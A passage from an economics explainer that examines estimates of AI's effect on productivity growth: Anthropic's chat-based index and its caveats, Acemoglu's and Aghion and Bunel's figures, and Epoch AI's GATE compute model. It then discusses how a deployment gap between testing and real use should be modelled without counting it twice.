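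Claude's estimates of how long tasks take are also rough. Anthropic tested them on 1,000 software tasks with known durations. Their rank correlation with the actual times was 0.44, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own forecasts, though the developers knew the project and Claude saw only a title and a description. Claude tended to overestimate short tasks and underestimate long ones.

A more serious problem is that the calculation takes the success rate from chats, where users chose which tasks to bring, and applies it to every instance of those tasks in the US economy. This is a distribution shift between the test (the chats) and the deployment (the economy). If AI would succeed on only half of all instances, the estimate would fall from 1.2 points to 0.9.

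The choice of which tasks to include changes the estimate more than any plausible correction for failures. Appel and colleagues counted only tasks that appeared at least 200 times in a million conversations, a cut-off they chose because it reproduced the earlier result. When they included every task that appeared at least 15 times, the estimate before adjusting for success rose from 1.8 points to about 5.

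The AI models are also out of date, since most of the conversations were with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in November 2025. Newer models can do more tasks and should fail less often on each one. The measured success rate still might not rise much, because people bring harder work to better models.

Anthropic has published two later editions of its index, and neither lists a new estimate of productivity growth among its main findings. In the March edition (Anthropic, 2026), which used data from February, the ten most common tasks had fallen from 24% of chats to 19%, and personal use had risen from 35% to 42%. The average US wage for the tasks people brought had fallen from $49.30 an hour to $47.90. These changes suggest that people were using chats for more ordinary tasks, which would make the data somewhat more representative of the economy.

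The March edition also found that people who had used Claude for at least six months succeeded about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. The difference was 3 to 4 points among people doing similar tasks. Some failures may therefore disappear as users gain experience, though people who got poor results may also have stopped using Claude before six months.

By the June edition (Anthropic, 2026), long-running work by agents had become a much larger part of Claude's use, so Anthropic changed how it collects and classifies data. It also surveyed about 9,700 users, and 86% said AI had made their work faster. This is weak evidence for the size of the gain, since the developers in METR's first trial wrongly believed the same.

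### Acemoglu's discount for hard tasks

The economist Daron Acemoglu used the same theorem in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, first circulated in 2024, but made a much lower estimate, that AI would raise total factor productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. Anthropic's 1.8 points of labour productivity correspond to about 1.1% a year in total factor productivity. Acemoglu took the savings from early experiments with language models rather than from chats.

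Acemoglu then lowered the estimate to 0.53%, because the experiments had mostly covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn, such as simple writing, where it is clear what a good result looks like. In harder tasks, such as diagnosing a persistent cough, the right decision depends on the context, and there may be no objective measure of success to learn from. Acemoglu expected AI to save less on these tasks.

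Acemoglu's discount reduces the total by a fifth. This would happen if, for example, a quarter of the affected work were hard and AI saved only a fifth as much on it as on the rest (1 − 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.8). In effect, he allowed for a deployment gap between the experiments and the rest of the economy. But nobody had measured the savings on hard tasks, so he had to judge how large the discount should be.

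In 2024, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used Acemoglu's framework with inputs from their own reading of the evidence. They estimated that AI would add between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points to productivity growth each year, with a median of 0.68. Their lowest figure is about the same as Acemoglu's 0.66% spread over ten years. The estimates therefore depend far more on how many tasks AI is assumed to affect, and how much it is assumed to save on each, than on a discount of one-fifth.

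The division between easy and hard tasks also changes over time. The experiments used models from around 2023, and agents in 2026 can search a firm's files for some of the context those models lacked. An economist repeating the exercise today would have to reclassify the tasks.

### From computing power to automated tasks

*GATE* (2025), a model of the world economy from Epoch AI, simulates investment in AI instead of starting from measured savings. This investment increases *effective compute*, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of tasks, which raises output and pays for more investment.

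Leaving out a small starting share, the rule for automation is

share of tasks AI can do = 1 − log₁₀(T/C) / Δ.

C is the effective compute behind the most capable system, and T is the amount needed to automate every task. Δ, which Epoch AI calls the "FLOP gap", is the number of tenfold increases in compute between the point where automation starts to matter and the point where it is complete. If Δ is 4, automation starts to matter when C is one ten-thousandth of T, and the system can do half of all tasks when C is 1% of T.

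The model then calculates the number of "digital workers" available for each automated task by dividing the computing power assigned to the task by the amount that replaces one person, which is greater for harder tasks. *GATE* combines the tasks with a formula like the one for the claims handler, always with σ below 1, so tasks that still need people limit output. Users can assume that displaced workers either move freely to those tasks or never move.

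The equations linking compute to output have no term for errors, or for performance that is lower in use than in testing. In the model, once a system has enough compute for a task, its digital workers do the task as well as the people they replace. Epoch AI acknowledges that the model leaves out data availability and quality, which could make its timelines too optimistic. A user could allow for a gap by choosing a higher T, if T stands for the compute needed to do the work reliably and not just to pass a test.

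### Three ways to add a gap

An economist could add a deployment gap to a model like *GATE* by raising the compute that each task requires, delaying each task's automation, or lowering the output of each digital worker. These methods give very different forecasts when AI improves quickly, though they might all seem reasonable when progress is slow.

With Δ set to 4, the table compares a gap that requires ten times as much compute for every task, one that delays automation by a year, and one that makes digital workers 20% less productive. Effective compute grows about threefold a year in the slower case (tenfold every two years) and tenfold a year in the faster case.

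| How the gap enters | Slower progress | Faster progress |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the compute per task | 2 years behind, 25 points fewer tasks automated | 1 year behind, 25 points fewer |
| One-year delay | 1 year behind, 12.5 points fewer | 1 year behind, 25 points fewer |
| 20% less output per digital worker | Same tasks automated, 10 weeks to make up the output | Same tasks automated, 5 weeks |

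Faster progress shortens the wait when the gap is a higher requirement. When the gap is a fixed one-year delay, faster progress increases the output lost, because more tasks become possible during that year. Lower output per worker has the smallest effect, since running 25% more digital workers makes up for it, and compute soon grows enough to run them.

The effect on total output differs even more. Suppose AI does half of all tasks, digital workers supply ten times as much of each as people did, σ is 0.5 and displaced workers don't move. The combined output of all tasks falls by only 2% if the digital workers become 20% less productive, but by 29% if a higher requirement reduces the share of automated tasks from 50% to 25%.

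The right way to represent the gap depends on its cause. If a system fails on novel cases until a more capable model replaces it, the gap is a higher requirement. If the firm has to collect local data, run a silent trial or wait for a regulator, the gap is a delay, and better models may do little to shorten it. Rework and discarded results lower the output per digital worker. More computing power can make up for that loss only if someone can tell good results from bad, because running more copies of a system also produces more undetected errors.

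### Counting the gap twice

When researchers measure how much a tool helps people with their real work, the result already reflects the tool's errors on that work and the time people spend correcting them. A forecaster who subtracts the deployment gap from such an estimate counts the gap twice.

Korinek and colleagues take their gains per use from field trials and leading firms. These gains start at 0.30 to 0.45 in logarithms, about a quarter of the 1.6 that Anthropic estimated from chats. Gains of that size mean people produce about 35% to 57% more in the same time, while Anthropic's estimate implies they produce five times as much. Anthropic notes that randomised trials have found time savings of 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and in some cases a loss of time.

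Adjusting for success lowers the gain from chats from 1.6 to about 1.1, which explains less than half of this difference. The rest could come from work people do outside the chat (such as checking and editing), the kinds of task they bring to it, or the older models used in many of the trials.

Replacing the chat gains in Anthropic's calculation with the field gains, and changing nothing else, would lower the estimate of extra growth from 1.8 percentage points a year to about 0.3 to 0.5. Also multiplying by the 67% success rate would lower it to between 0.2 and 0.3 points, but would count the same failures twice. The same double counting would lower the productivity gain in Korinek and colleagues' middle scenario from 3.2% to 2.2%.

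The gap can also affect productivity estimates through the share of tasks done with AI. Firms stop using a tool where it fails too often, so a measured rate of use already leaves out many of the worst cases. An economist who starts from that rate should use a success rate that also excludes the abandoned cases.

A further discount is justified when a forecast extends to work that the trial did not cover, and Acemoglu's adjustment is meant for this case. If the insurer measured its savings in the farming region, the result already reflects the novel claims, which made up a quarter of the trial, so it should subtract nothing more for them. It still needs a discount for barn claims if it measured its savings on city claims, few of which are novel.
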